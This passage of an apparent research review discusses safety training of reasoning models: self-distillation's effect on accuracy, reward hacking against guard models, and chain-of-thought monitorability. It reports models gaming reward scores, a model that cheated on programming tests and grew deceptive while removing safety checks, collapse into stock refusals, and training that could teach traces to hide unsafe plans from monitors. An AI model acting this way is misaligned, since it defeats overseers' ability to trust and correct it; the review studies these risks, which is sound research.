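The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the responses without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view. Because both sets contained only the model's own correct responses, neither wrong answers nor another writer's text can explain the difference. Kim, Luo and colleagues argue that the second set taught the model to write as confidently as if it already knew the solution, which leaves it less able to notice mistakes when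 it has no help.

On-policy training with SDPO, the self-distillation method based on reverse KL, did not solve the problem. When the teacher was given the full solution, training the same model on about 14,000 problems lowered its performance by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on another competition test, while GRPO brought small gains on both. Hiding the solution's reasoning trace from the teacher reduced the decline. Updating the teacher during training made the decline worse, because a more confident student became a still more confident teacher. Liu and colleagues also saw reasoning decline when they repeatedly replaced their safety teacher with the student.

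The responses also became much shorter, so the loss of doubt may not be the whole cause. To test the effect of doubt more directly, Kim, Luo and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO. Performance fell again, though less than with SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related experiment that used SFT on 800 of a model's own traces, written without expressions of doubt. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in all four models tested. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, it fell from 50% to 30%, or from 15 to 9 correct answers on a test of only 30 problems.

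Self-distillation works well on narrower tasks. In chemistry, where the training questions fall into six types, SDPO made responses shorter and more accurate. When Kim, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly raised the training score and made responses up to eight times shorter. But the model did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks when it was trained on fewer problems. Safety training that covers few kinds of request may have the same weakness, since an attacker can look for kinds it doesn't cover.

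A safety teacher usually receives an instruction instead of a worked solution, and the measured losses are smaller than with teachers that receive solutions. For example, OPSA lowered reasoning accuracy by one to three points in Liu and colleagues' tests. A model may also need words such as "wait" to abandon an unsafe plan. A teacher that suppresses these words on mathematics problems could weaken this ability too, although none of these experiments tested that.

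### When the judge is wrong

A guard's mistakes can do more damage as a reward than as a filter. Suppose that 9% of a model's answers to a harmful prompt are safe, 90% are unsafe and score 0, and 1% are unsafe in a way that the guard misses. If the guard filters a fixed data set, one in ten of the answers it keeps will be unsafe. Now suppose that the guard's score is the reward, and that it gives the safe answers 0.90 and the missed unsafe ones 0.99. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises the reward is

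$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

About 40% of this policy's answers would be unsafe at $\beta = 0.05$, and almost all would be at $\beta = 0.01$. Real training stops well before this optimum but moves in the same direction. Reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring mistakes more common, whereas a fixed filter lets mistakes through in proportion to how often they occur.

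The clearest measurements come from outside safety training. In mathematics, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models raised their reward model scores by adding correct but unnecessary steps, or by writing very few steps, without getting more answers right. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit a reward for programming and also became more sycophantic, even though nothing had rewarded sycophancy. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that optimising only for a safety judge's score can have similar effects in a model that generates test attacks.

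A flawed reward can also make a model less safe. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, it became more deceptive about its tool use and more likely to remove safety checks that blocked its task. Both behaviours became rarer in a comparison model that did not learn to cheat. This reward was for programming, but a flawed safety reward might also teach a model that it can succeed by satisfying the checker.

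The nearest measured case in safety training is TARS, which collapsed into stock refusals when trained on harmful prompts alone. The moderation tool correctly rated these refusals as safe, so the fault lay in what the reward left out. Errors in the tool's ratings would be harder to detect. Having people or an unrelated moderation tool label samples throughout training would show whether the reward keeps rising after actual safety has stopped improving.

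### Whether traces stay informative

A reasoning trace is also evidence about what a model is doing. A monitor, usually another model, can read it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. Training that rewards traces for looking safe may make them less informative without making the behaviour any safer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to this risk in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

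OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It reports that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. The overall result could hide a decline on tasks that need little reasoning, and it does not cover training that targets the content of the trace. If longer reasoning does make monitoring easier, self-distillation that shortens traces could make models harder to monitor, and accuracy scores would not show this.

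OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that reasoning traces stay useful to monitors. *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* disclosed that automated graders had accidentally scored the traces of some released models. OpenAI corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that monitorability had declined. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Because the accidental grading was limited, the finding does not show that heavier or deliberate grading would be harmless. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

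This policy conflicts with safety methods that supervise the trace. RAPO rewards the safety analysis at the start of the trace, SARA rewards safe reasoning, and Jia and colleagues' reward model scores the trace and the answer together. On-policy distillation supervises every token of the trace. It may be less risky than training with a reward, because it doesn't search for text that a judge scores highly. But a student can still learn to leave out an unsafe thought that its teacher would not have written, while keeping the tendency that produced it.

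Which drawback matters more depends on who reads the trace. If users can see it, unsafe reasoning can do harm by itself, which is a reason to supervise it. If only a monitor reads it, training the model not to state harmful plans openly could remove a useful warning. A developer could instead reward only the answer and hide or filter the trace before users see it.

RECAP and Self-ReSET come close to this compromise, because they use traces to choose starting points but reward only the final answer. Traces could still become less informative, because training on answers can also change how the model reasons. This is a particular risk for Self-ReSET. If unsafe reasoning became harder to recognise, its guard would flag fewer traces, which would leave fewer failures to train on and look like progress. Developers could check for this by running OpenAI's publicly released monitorability tests on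 the same model before and after safety training.
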